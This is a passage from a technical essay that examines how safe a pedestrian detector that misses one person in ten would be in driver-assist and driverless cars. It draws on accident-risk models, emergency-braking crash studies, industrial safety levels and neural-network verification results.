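The consequences for a 90 percent detector are large. If serious accidents rise in proportion to misses, the 2025 results imply about 1.1 serious accidents in 100,000 hours at a miss rate of one in ten. That is almost exactly the target the 2022 car exceeded 200 times over. (Popov and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they regard even 1 miss in 1,000 as probably very optimistic.)

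| Assumptions | Encounters per hour | Chance that a miss ends in harm | Accepted rate | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lala, hard conditions | 100 | 1 | 5.5 deaths in 10 million hours | 5.5 in a billion |
| Lala, good conditions | 10 | 1 | 5.5 deaths in 10 million hours | 5.5 in 100 million |
| Popov and colleagues, 2022 | 197 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 severe accident in 100,000 hours | 5 in 10,000 |
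| Popov and colleagues, 2025 | Varies with road and speed | Not stated for this experiment | 1 serious accident in 100,000 hours | 9 in 100 |

The 2025 model is more useful for comparing misses in different places than for setting a limit. Misses between junctions led to more serious accidents than misses at junctions when speeds were higher, but the reverse was true at low speeds. Popov and colleagues conclude that a developer should first improve detection in fast driving between junctions. This ranking depends less on the absolute level of risk than a limit would.

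### Which numbers anyone has measured

For the 2022 model, the inputs and their origins are as follows:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards per hour | 197 | Recordings of human drivers on German motorways |
| How long the detector overlooks an object | A handful of images to about 50 | Test of one lidar detector on public data |
| Probability of overlooking a hazard | Up to 1 in 1,000 | Chosen; an earlier estimate was 1 in 100 |
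| Chance of an accident after late detection | 1 or 2 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Chance of an accident after a false alarm | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Assumed |

How many misses the system can tolerate depends mostly on the assumed chance that a late detection leads to an accident. If a car encounters 197 hazards an hour, a detector that catches 90 percent of them would meet the target if one miss in 2 million ended in an accident. If one miss in 100 did, the car could miss only 5 hazards in a million.

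Simulations give no single value for $q$ either, because it depends strongly on the situation. In the highway simulations of attacks on lidar, where the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, 27 percent of runs ended in a collision. But Piazzoni and colleagues' simulated car could avoid a collision while detecting the vehicle ahead only a small part of the time, as long as the gaps between detections were short. The simulated attacks came at much more dangerous moments than most of the close approaches in the motorway recordings, so multiplying the 27 percent by 197 hazards an hour would overstate the collision rate.

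The model's treatment of delay is also doubtful. Popov and colleagues varied the average time the car overlooked a hazard from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, then tried delays about ten times longer, and saw no visible effect on safety. They conclude that developers need not estimate this delay precisely. But the model assumes that every late detection is equally likely to end in an accident, however late it comes, so the result follows from that assumption. A car at 115 km/h travels 26 metres in 0.8 seconds and 102 metres in 3.2 seconds, a difference that very likely matters for safety.

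In a related model, *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) treat misses and danger as independent. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error will cause a collision. They aim for a million hours between collisions, ten times the interval they give for severe accidents with human drivers. For following another car on a German motorway, they find that the perception error rate has to stay below 1 in 100,000. This rate is measured over driving time and counts only errors that change what the planner does, so it doesn't translate into a recall figure.

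Multiplying the average miss rate by the average chance that a miss causes an accident works if the two are independent, but detectors tend to do worst in the dark, in the rain and beside parked vans, where a miss is also most likely to end in a collision. In the invented runway example, the miss rate is 0.05 in 90 percent of encounters and 0.55 in the other 10 percent, which averages 0.1. If a miss ends in an accident 1 time in 100,000 in the easy encounters and 91 times in 100,000 in the hard ones, the chance that a miss would cause an accident is 1 in 10,000 when averaged over all encounters, whether or not they include a miss. Multiplying the two averages gives one accident in 100,000 encounters, but the true figure is about five, nearly all in the hard conditions.

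Popov and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies could measure $q$ by recording how many hazards do and don't lead to accidents. They add that the estimate becomes less certain as accidents become rarer. A good detector makes $q$ harder to estimate because it produces few misses to count.

### Backing up a driver

The analysis so far assumes that no driver is watching the road. Most detectors in use today are in cars whose drivers are supposed to watch it, and for those cars the useful comparison is between crashes with the system and crashes without it.

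Aviation has a measure for this. Engineers who design *detect-and-avoid* systems, which help an aircraft keep clear of others, simulate a large set of encounters with and without the system and calculate the *risk ratio*:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without the system})}$$

A ratio of 0.3 means that 30 percent of the risk remains, and any ratio above 1 means that the system adds more risk than it removes. The numerator includes near collisions that the system itself causes, which a detection rate leaves out. For example, the system might turn an aircraft into the path of another that would have passed safely.

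Field studies of automatic emergency braking estimate the same kind of ratio from real crashes. Researchers can't simply count crashes, because newer cars may be driven more, or by different people. PARTS and the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute therefore compare crashes that the system should prevent, such as hitting the car ahead, with control crashes that it shouldn't affect:

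$$\text{risk ratio} \approx \frac{(\text{relevant crashes} / \text{control crashes})_{\text{cars with the system}}}{(\text{relevant crashes} / \text{control crashes})_{\text{cars without it}}}$$

They also adjust for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the model of car. For its 2025 study of injuries, PARTS linked records of 98 million cars from nine manufacturers with police reports from 16 states. UMTRI (2026), as the Michigan institute is known, matched about 12 million General Motors cars with more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. The table adds the risk ratio that each reduction implies:

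| Study | Crashes | Reduction | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTS | Hitting the vehicle ahead, all | 49.1 percent | 0.51 |
| PARTS | Hitting the vehicle ahead, moderate or worse injury | 55.3 percent | 0.45 |
| PARTS | Hitting the vehicle ahead, serious or fatal injury | 41.8 percent | 0.58 |
| UMTRI | Hitting the vehicle ahead, minor or worse injury | 57 percent | 0.43 |
| PARTS | Hitting pedestrians, cyclists and similar, any injury | 8.5 percent | 0.92 |
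| UMTRI | Hitting pedestrians, any injury | 35 percent | 0.65 |

Emergency braking thus leaves about half of all rear-end crashes unprevented, five times the "one in ten" of the original argument, yet it is still one of the most effective safety devices in recent cars. CarExpert's *Yes this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* reports that Australia made it compulsory in new cars from March 2025. These crash reductions show that a backup can fail often and still be worth having, although they are not detection rates, since a car can detect an obstacle but brake too late, or only soon enough to soften the impact.

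The result for rear-end crashes is solid. NHTSA's *PARTS* found a 48 percent reduction with its crash-based method and 50 percent in a separate analysis using each car's mileage. The estimate for pedestrians is much less certain. PARTS puts the reduction at 8.5 percent, with a range of 3.6 to 13.2 percent, while UMTRI's figure is four times as high. UMTRI studied only pedestrians and one manufacturer's cars from 2020 onward. PARTS combined nine manufacturers, included cars from 2015, and also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. Newer cars did better in the PARTS data too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

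PARTS found emergency braking less effective in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. In its 2026 study, PARTS found that cars with the system made up more than their usual share of rear-end crashes on curves, on wintry roads and with older drivers. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. PARTS treats these patterns as places to look for weaknesses because the 2026 study did not measure effectiveness directly. In both studies, PARTS could not tell whether a system was switched on when the car crashed.

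### Taking the driver's place

Suppose an attentive driver fails to react in 1 encounter out of 10,000 (an invented figure) and a detector misses 1 out of 10.

| Who watches the road | Encounters in which nobody reacts |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 1 in 10,000 |
| Driver with the detector as a backup | 1 in 100,000 |
| Detector alone | 1 in 10 |

As a backup, the detector removes 90 percent of the accidents, a risk ratio of 0.1. If it replaces the driver, it multiplies the accidents by 1,000. Whether 90 percent is safe therefore depends on whether a driver is also watching the road. In AAA's night-time tests, the four cars avoided hitting a dummy in ordinary clothing in 12 of 20 runs. That is a great help to a driver who has failed to brake, but a driverless car that hit 8 of the 20 pedestrians who walked in front of it would be unacceptable.

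The calculation for the backup assumes that the driver's lapses and the detector's misses are independent. This is reasonable for distraction, since whether a driver looks at a phone doesn't depend on how well the detector is working. It is less reasonable in the dark, where the driver and the detector may both miss a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road.

It also assumes that the driver stays as alert as before. If a detector misses one encounter in ten, and the driver comes to rely on it and fails to react ten times as often, the benefit is gone. Emergency braking has a risk ratio of about 0.5, so drivers would cancel its benefit by failing to react twice as often. They evidently haven't, because the field studies count actual crashes, including any caused by carelessness the system encourages. Emergency braking rarely does anything a driver would notice, so drivers have little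 reason to relax.

Drivers have more reason to pay less attention when a system steers and brakes all the time. The PARTS figures for steering aids are inconclusive on whether they do. Systems that warned of lane departures and steered the car back reduced crashes in which a single car left the road by 5.3 percent. When the system also kept the car centered in its lane, the reduction was 4.4 percent, and the two ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. Continuous steering may have made drivers less attentive, or drivers may have switched it off.

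In the Tempe crash, the operator was not watching the road, so a system that engineers had developed with a human backup was in practice the only safeguard. A realistic estimate for such a car would multiply the detector's miss rate by the probability that the operator is looking away, using the probability for someone who has watched a car drive itself for hours rather than for an ordinary driver.

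The safety objective for the taxiing aircraft in Pai's example allows 2 missed signs in 10,000 operations. This loose objective likewise depends on pilots looking out for the signs themselves.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

General industrial safety practice makes a similar distinction. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety functions in plants and machines, grades them in four *safety integrity levels*. For a function that has to act only rarely, such as a valve that closes in an emergency, the levels limit the probability that it fails when needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, they limit dangerous failures per hour:

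| Level | Rare use: failures per demand | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, summarizes level 1, the lowest level for rarely used functions, as at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands. Strictly, the probability of failure must be below 0.1, so a function that fails 10 percent of the time is just outside level 1. That rate is poor by this standard, but a function that fails slightly less often still counts as a safety function.

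The limits per demand apply only if the function has to act no more than once a year. At one demand a year, the two columns roughly agree. A function that fails once in 10 demands would then have a dangerous failure every 10 years, or about every 88,000 hours, which is close to the upper limit for frequent use. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers must use the hourly limits for functions in frequent demand, where every dangerous failure counts as a hazard.

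If a driver needs emergency braking less than once a year, the system belongs in the first column. A detector that replaces the driver on Popov and colleagues' motorway has to act 197 times an hour, so at a 10 percent miss rate it fails about 20 times an hour, which is 2 million times the limit for level 1. The comparison is rough, because most of those misses would cause no harm and because the standard's limits are for equipment failures, whereas a detector misses people while working as designed. It still explains how two engineers can disagree completely about whether a 10 percent miss rate is tolerable.

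### What false alarms add

A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind, so the accident rate needs another term:

$$\lambda = r\,m\,q + f\,c$$

where $f$ is the number of false alarms per hour that make the car brake and $c$ is the probability that one of them ends in an accident. (This version leaves out wrong responses to hazards that the car detects in time.)

Estimates of $c$ are as weak as those of $q$. Lala expects a false alarm to cause only "a rough ride". Popov and colleagues (2022) assume at most 1 accident per 100,000 false alarms, and under that assumption false alarms made no noticeable difference in their model. Oboril and colleagues argue on physical grounds that the risk is usually small. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm that makes a car brake at full force can cause a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. In the German recordings,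 false alarms had to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences, so Oboril and colleagues left false alarms out of the analysis. The result could differ on a busy road with impatient drivers.

How far developers should lower the detector's threshold depends on $c$. With the 2022 model's figures, cutting the miss rate from 10 to 5 percent prevents about one accident per 1,000 hours. That gain would justify nearly 1,000 extra false alarms an hour if one false alarm in a million ends in an accident, but only one an hour if one in 1,000 does. Passengers would not tolerate a car that braked needlessly 1,000 times an hour, so in the first case comfort would limit false alarms well before accident risk did.

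Field data on the harm from false braking are scarce. CarExpert mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models but gives no figures. The main crash studies could hide this harm. UMTRI gives being struck from behind as an example of a control crash, meaning one that emergency braking shouldn't affect. If false alarms caused more equipped cars to be struck from behind, control crashes would rise and the system would look more effective than it is. The mileage-based check is somewhat reassuring because it doesn't rely on control crashes and found nearly the same reduction.

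A backup can keep false alarms rare by waiting until a collision is almost certain, since the driver will usually have braked by then. The one-second delay in Uber's system served the same purpose, but it relied on the operator watching the road.

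## What it means that a detector is opaque

Nobody can inspect a trained detector's *weights*, the numbers that training sets inside the network, and work out how it will respond to an untested image. Engineers still have more to go on than the measured detection rate, contrary to the conclusion of Premise 4. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how much hidden ankles raise a detector's miss rate, and Salvi and colleagues identified night-time images on which another detector is unreliable. Both teams compared results across images, which doesn't require understanding the weights. Opacity removes only the evidence that engineers normally get by inspecting a design, but that is a serious loss for the most dangerous functions.

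### Randomness, size, secrecy and missing specifications

Pai explains that a neural network, though often called unpredictable, is a fixed function $f$ once training stops, and the same input always produces the same output. Its errors are *systematic*, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get the same image wrong every time. The network in Burton's example scored two video frames very differently because they differed slightly in ways a person could not see.

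The probability in a failure rate comes from the inputs. Pai defines it as

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is how often the input $x$ occurs, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network's response to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. A car that moves from a sunny city to a foggy one therefore gets a new failure probability with the same network. Engineers can also replay a miss as often as they like while they look for its cause, which would be much harder if the network failed at random.

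*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, confuses the two ideas. It argues that a trained network violates the assumption that the same input gives the same output. That can be true of a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance, but it is false of a fixed detector.

Opacity is different from size. A navigation database may have millions of entries, but a person can check any one of them. The networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have only 300 neurons each, yet a person can't read their weights as rules for turning. Abrecht and colleagues give two reasons why people can't understand a network that processes images. The network learns its own features from the pixels, and most of these make little sense to people. It then combines them through so many non-linear steps that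 nobody can follow how they lead to the output. Using a smaller network helps only with the second problem.

Opacity is different from secrecy. Anyone can download YOLO and DETR detectors like the five that Vassilev and colleagues tested and inspect every weight, but the weights don't show why all five missed a half-hidden stop sign at the same moment. A supplier's braking code may be secret, but the supplier's own engineers can read it. A regulator can end secrecy by demanding disclosure, but its experts still couldn't interpret a detector's weights.

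A detector also lacks a written specification, since nobody has defined in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it isn't clear how one would specify that an image contains a car. The training examples have to serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete. But a pedestrian detector written by hand would also lack a specification, even if every line of the program were readable. Conversely, the ACAS Xu networks are unreadable, but their developers wrote down ten precise properties that the networks should have.

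### What inspection tells engineers about ordinary software

Software errors are also systematic, because they come from developers' mistakes rather than wear. Pai points out that the aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They require developers to work rigorously enough to find and correct their mistakes, with more rigour required when a failure could do more harm. The software standard DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Much of the evidence comes from people examining the program itself.

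Developers begin by tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that this shows both that the code fulfils every requirement and that there is no extra code. If a requirement states that an alert must sound within 85 metres of a no-entry sign, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with 85. But no particular weights in a network correspond to the requirement to find pedestrians at 22 metres, because the same weights also help to reject lamp posts and do everything else the network does.

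Code review is less effective for a similar reason. The program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a reviewer can confirm that it does them correctly, but the network's behaviour depends on the numbers being multiplied, including its weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows. The developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file produces. That is practical for a short table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

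Testers of ordinary software also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test reaches a branch that runs only when an aircraft taxis faster than 30 knots, either a test is missing or the program contains code that nobody asked for. Stricter versions of the measure require tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. But a typical neural network has hardly any branches, and every image goes through the same arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100 percent code coverage, so full coverage doesn't show that a detector has been tested thoroughly.

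The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean worked out a substitute for tracing code while studying a runway detector. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), they recommend tracing the data to its origins and checking that it covers the intended operations. Training should be repeatable and settle on a stable result, and developers should verify the finished model's performance. These checks can catch careless development, but they don't show what the network has learned. Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks can perform equally well in training but have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

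Even so, an opaque network can still meet some certification standards. Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet every DO-178C objective at level D, the second lowest. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write code. Level D doesn't require anyone to trace or review low-level requirements, so tests against the readable high-level requirements are enough. This level covers minor failures, the severity that Pai's example assigns to a missing alert while pilots are watching for signs themselves. Higher levels add objectives for low-level requirements, some of which developers can't meet for a network.

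### The argument from opacity

Premise 4 is a crude version of a much better argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe a "dependability perspective", according to which the people who build and assess a critical system must understand almost completely how it works. The implementation of a learned component is opaque, and tests can try only a small fraction of the situations it may meet. Set out in steps, the argument is:

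1. High assurance requires a reason to believe that a component is right on inputs that nobody has tested.
2. Such a reason comes from a specification and a design that people can inspect against it.
3. A learned detector has neither.

Conclusion: nobody can give high assurance for a learned detector.

This version allows for evidence other than the detection rate, as long as that evidence does not provide high assurance. Its conclusion concerns only the detector, not the whole vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safeguards outside the model, and in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) they urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" more than "safe AI". They also see merit in the opposing "trustworthiness perspective", which holds that careful development, analysis and testing can give some assurance for the learned component itself.

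Statisticians would object to step 2, because a random sample of encounters gives a reason to expect a certain failure rate in other encounters, even if nobody understands the network. They would be correct, but this reason is weaker for stricter targets, and it holds only while future encounters resemble the sample. Testers could realistically show that a system misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000, but testing alone could not show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much assurance counts as "high".

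Step 3 is too strong, because a partial specification is possible. Boyue Caroline Hu and colleagues proposed one in a 2022 paper, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They altered photographs, for example by blurring them, and asked about 2,000 people to recognise what was in them. Their specification requires that if a change doesn't affect people's answers, it doesn't affect the network's either. They could check this automatically, and found weaknesses in existing image classifiers that other methods had missed.

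Hu and colleagues' specification covers altered versions of existing images, such as a known pedestrian behind added fog, but gives no rule for a pedestrian unlike any in those images. A specification is also useful for untested images only if someone can show that the network meets it on them, and Hu and colleagues check this only by testing a sample.

A proof could close that gap, because a computer can sometimes prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a range, even though no person can read the network. This would supply the reason required in step 1 without the readable design of step 2. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such proofs work for networks with few inputs but not at the scale of perception, which also lacks formal specifications. The 2026 proof results discussed below largely support them.

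The most familiar objection is that human drivers are opaque too. An examiner can't inspect an applicant's brain, watches the applicant drive for less than an hour, and then grants a licence that may last for decades. But the examiner knows a great deal about people in general. Someone who can recognise adults in the road can recognise children, and everyone knows that fog and tiredness make drivers miss things. That knowledge doesn't carry over to detectors, which missed far more children than adults in Li and colleagues' tests. Every car in a fleet may also carry the same network, and so have the same blind spot, whereas human drivers differ from one another.

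These replies explain why a short driving test is enough for a person and not for a network, but they don't justify step 2. Society accepts human drivers largely because they have a long record and fail in familiar ways, and a detector could in principle acquire both advantages. No one has established that human drivers meet the high-assurance standard either, and the US road death rate that Lala cites is far higher than aviation would accept from level A software. The argument from opacity is very strong if a detector has to match flight-control software, but it sets a higher standard than the task requires if the detector only has to match a human driver.

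### A readable rule and an unreadable network

Suppose a driverless truck can use either of two detectors. One is a readable rule that reports a person wherever the lidar shows an upright object between 1.4 and 2.1 metres tall. It finds 90 percent of people. The other is an unreadable network that finds 99.99 percent. Both figures are invented, and they are rates per encounter, not per image. In 10,000 encounters, the rule would miss 1,000 people and the network would miss one.

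On a public street, the network is clearly the better choice. Being able to explain why the rule missed a seated man does not stop the truck from hitting him. To match the network, the designers would have to prevent harm in 999 of every 1,000 encounters that the rule misses. They might manage this in a fenced warehouse, because the rule's misses are frequent but mostly known, which makes them easier to guard against. For example, the designers can see from the rule that it overlooks anyone who sits or crouches, so they could add a light beam near the floor that stops the truck for anything low.

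The network's rare misses could all fall on the same group. If wheelchair users make up one encounter in 20,000, the network could miss every one of them and still find 99.99 percent of people. Nobody would see this in the weights, and testers could discover it only if somebody thought to include enough wheelchair users. The rule's height limit makes the same problem obvious before any test.

The comparison also assumes that the 99.99 percent figure is correct. A tester can't confirm that figure by seeing the detector find 100 people out of 100, because a detector that finds only 97 percent would do the same about one time in twenty. Even an engineer who reads the rule couldn't tell from its wording that black clothing can absorb so much laser light that the lidar shows no object at all.

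### What explanations reveal

Researchers have tried to recover some of the lost evidence by explaining networks after training. A *saliency map* colours an image according to how much each pixel affects the result. In its simplest form, the importance of pixel $x_i$ is

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $s$ is the score for "pedestrian". The map is bright where a slight change to the pixel would change the score most. Other methods cover one patch of the image after another and record how far the score drops.

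Saliency maps are good at exposing shortcuts. Fraunhofer IKS's *Playing it safe with machine learning* gives the example of a network that might distinguish polar bears from grizzlies by the amount of snow in the image. The National Academies report a real case in which a system for distinguishing bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A saliency map that highlights the snow instead of the bear reveals the mistake. A pedestrian detector could likewise come to rely on crosswalk stripes, and would then perform poorly on people who cross elsewhere.

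A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network is sensitive to, but not which features it responds to there. If the map highlights a pedestrian's legs, the network may be responding to their shape, their motion blur or the contrast between trousers and road. Each map also covers only one image, so sensible maps for a thousand images don't show that the next image will produce one.

Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still produced much the same maps. These mostly traced the edges in the picture, which look convincing to a person whatever the network does. Other methods passed the test. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, concludes that visual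 explanations help developers and are useful for analysing errors, but can't supply a complete safety argument.

*Concept-based* explanation uses ideas that people already have, such as "wheel" or "leg". One way is to build the concepts in. Fraunhofer IKS describes a network that learns to recognise vehicles from parts such as tyres and windscreens. If it overlooks a van, an engineer can check which part it failed to find. Another way is to look for concepts in a finished network. In a technique called TCAV, researchers feed the network images with and without stripes, for instance, and record the activity $a$ of one layer. They find the direction $v$ in which the activity changes when stripes are present, then calculate

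$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla s(a)\cdot v$$

which is positive if more "stripiness" would raise the score. The share of zebra images with a positive result shows how consistently stripes count in favour of "zebra".

Recognising a leg is also a learned task, which is a problem for safety. A readable rule that combines legs, torso and head into a person still relies on an unreadable detector for each part. The detector labelled "leg" may also respond to table legs, or to any dark vertical edge. TCAV also tests only the concepts that researchers thought to try, so it can't rule out that the network uses some other feature.

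The National Academies still listed better explanation methods as a need in 2025. They also recommend a simpler check, in which testers change something irrelevant, such as the background, and see whether the detector's output changes. Because this check tests behaviour, it works equally well on a network that nobody can explain. It can reveal a dependence on crosswalk stripes as well as a saliency map can, and it also measures the size of the effect.

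### What proofs about networks cover

*Formal verification* of a network means proving mathematically that its output has some property for every input in a stated range. Take a single neuron with score

$$s = \max(0,\ 2a - b)$$

and suppose that small changes to the image can move $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is $2 \times 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.5$. If the threshold for a detection is 0.4, no change in that range can cause a miss, even though the range contains infinitely many inputs.

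A verifier repeats this through all the layers, and the bounds grow looser with each one. Suppose two neurons pass on the value of $a$ and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only the ranges must allow for anything from $-0.2$ to 0.2. Better tools keep a formula in terms of the inputs, so that $a - a$ cancels. If the bounds are still too loose, these tools split the problem into smaller cases and bound each separately, a method called *branch and bound*. The tool eventually proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

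*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on a shared set of problems. ACAS Xu suits verification tools well because each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so a property can cover a whole region of possible encounters. In the original work on ACAS Xu, some proofs took days and others never finished, whereas the competition allows just under two minutes for each.

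Perception is much harder to verify. The competition's object-detection problem uses a version of YOLO with a much smaller core and colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a full high-definition camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. The tools have to prove that, after any small change to the image, the model still detects the same object in at least one box with a score above the threshold. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used the same simplified model a year earlier.

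The problem is also simplified at the output end, because its properties refer to the network's raw outputs. A working detector then applies *non-maximum suppression* to those outputs, which deletes overlapping boxes and keeps the one with the highest score, so a tiny change in a score can alter which box is kept. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of giving guarantees for detectors to this step, box matching and the prediction of box positions, and describes certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage.

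Even where proofs succeed, developers pay for them in accuracy. The competition includes classifiers whose developers trained them to be easy to verify. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small photographs in ten categories, on which ordinary networks are right more than 95 percent of the time. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network gets right and for which a tool also proves that no change up to the stated size would alter the answer:

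| Largest change to any pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 brightness steps | CNN-7 | 84 percent | 66 percent |
| 2 of 255 brightness steps | Wide CNN-7 | 85 percent | 60 percent |
| 8 of 255 brightness steps | CNN-7 | 57 percent | 35 percent |
| 8 of 255 brightness steps | Wide CNN-7 | 58 percent | 35 percent |

A change of 8 steps is about 3 percent of the brightness range, much less than the change fog makes to the image of a distant pedestrian. The wider network at 2 steps was slightly more accurate but had a lower certified accuracy. The best tool could not decide 14 percent of its cases within 1,000 seconds each.

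Changes in pixel brightness also poorly represent what happens on a road. Another problem in the competition is to check whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 40 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

The larger difficulty is that these properties don't cover accuracy. *Robustness* means that small changes to a given image don't change the answer. A detector that is robust on one image may still miss the next pedestrian, who wears a different coat on a different street. A tool can even prove that a detector is robust when it misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly altered copy. Proving accuracy would require a property such as "the detector reports every pedestrian", but nobody can define the set of images that contain a pedestrian.

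Tools can also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result counted as incorrect or as lacking a required counterexample. Agate, an early version still under development, had 955 such results, NeuralSAT had 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one among more than 3,000 problems solved. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found errors in the design and implementation of earlier certifiers, and presents one that is itself formally verified. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

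Developers can also limit a network's sensitivity by design. If $g$ is the network and $\delta$ a change to the image $x$, a *Lipschitz constant* $L$ guarantees that

$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

With $L = 1$, the output never changes by more than the image does. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is enough to control each layer. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt the SSD detector in this way and attacked it with small image changes designed to make it fail. They also trained a version of the rebuilt detector and an ordinary SSD on such attacks. Against new kinds of attack on Pascal VOC images, the rebuilt detector scored up to 15 points higher in mean average precision than the ordinary one.

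This is a useful counterexample to step 2 of the argument from opacity. The limit on sensitivity holds for every image, tested or not, and one can know this without reading the weights. But Lébé and colleagues left the part that predicts box positions unconstrained and did not certify the finished detector. One training setting also trades accuracy for robustness. A detector that hardly reacts to small changes may be harder to fool with a sticker, but it still has to react strongly to the few pixels that show a distant child.

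### Driving models without a list of objects

In a conventional system, the opaque part outputs a list of classified objects. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how programmers deliberately write the higher levels of perception, which turn this list into a model of the road and the people on it. A separate safety check can then simulate a proposed action in that model and reject the action if it would hit somebody. Most of the hazard analysis of the pedestrian crossing also started from errors in the list of objects, such as a missing pedestrian or a wrong label.

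A driving model trained end to end can go from camera images to a planned path without producing a list of detected objects. There may be no boxes or labels to check, in which case its detection rate is undefined. An analyst can still state that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, but can no longer tell whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected them and made a bad decision. A safety check that relied on the list needs another source of information.

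Many developers therefore train the model to give extra outputs. SparseDrive plans a path and also reports boxes around objects, so Liao and colleagues could score its detections. Kou and colleagues likewise split their end-to-end model into parts before analysing it. These outputs can be inspected, but the path may not depend on them. A model can output a correct box around a pedestrian while planning from other internal signals. There is some evidence that SparseDrive's boxes and path are connected, since training it to place boxes more safely also reduced simulated collisions.

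Other developers build models that explain their driving in words. In 2024, the British company Wayve presented LINGO-2, which drives and comments on its driving. The same year, Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental model that can write down the important objects and their positions before it plans a path. An engineer learns more from reading "pedestrian ahead, slowing down" than from seeing the path alone. But the sentence is also an output of the same opaque network, and it may not give the actual reason for the braking. Engineers can test whether the sentence and the path are connected by removing the pedestrian from the image and checking whether both change.

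Developers can also measure how often the car responds correctly in simulation and on the road. This rate covers whole encounters, which Premise 1 requires and a detection rate does not measure. But failures are harder to diagnose and correct when a model produces no labels. In Tempe, investigators could follow the changing labels second by second and trace the failure to a rule that Uber then corrected. If the model had produced no labels, Uber's engineers could have retrained it on similar scenes, but they would have had no rule to correct.

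## Redundant sensors and runtime monitors

A vehicle can be safer than its detector if something else finds the people the detector misses, or slows the vehicle down when the detector is unreliable. Premise 3 rules out both by assuming that every miss ends in harm. In practice, engineers add *redundant channels*, which detect the same objects by another method, and *runtime monitors*, which check the detector during operation and trigger a safe response when something seems wrong. Either helps only if it works in the encounters where the detector fails.

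### Two channels that each miss 10 percent

A *channel* is a sensor together with the software that interprets its data. Suppose a car has a camera channel and a lidar channel, and brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. Each channel misses 10 percent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of pedestrians, but if both channels always miss the same people, the figure stays at 10 percent and the second channel doesn't reduce the number missed.

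Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For two channels with the same miss rate $p$, the correlation $r$ between their misses compares the rate of shared misses with the rate that independence would produce:

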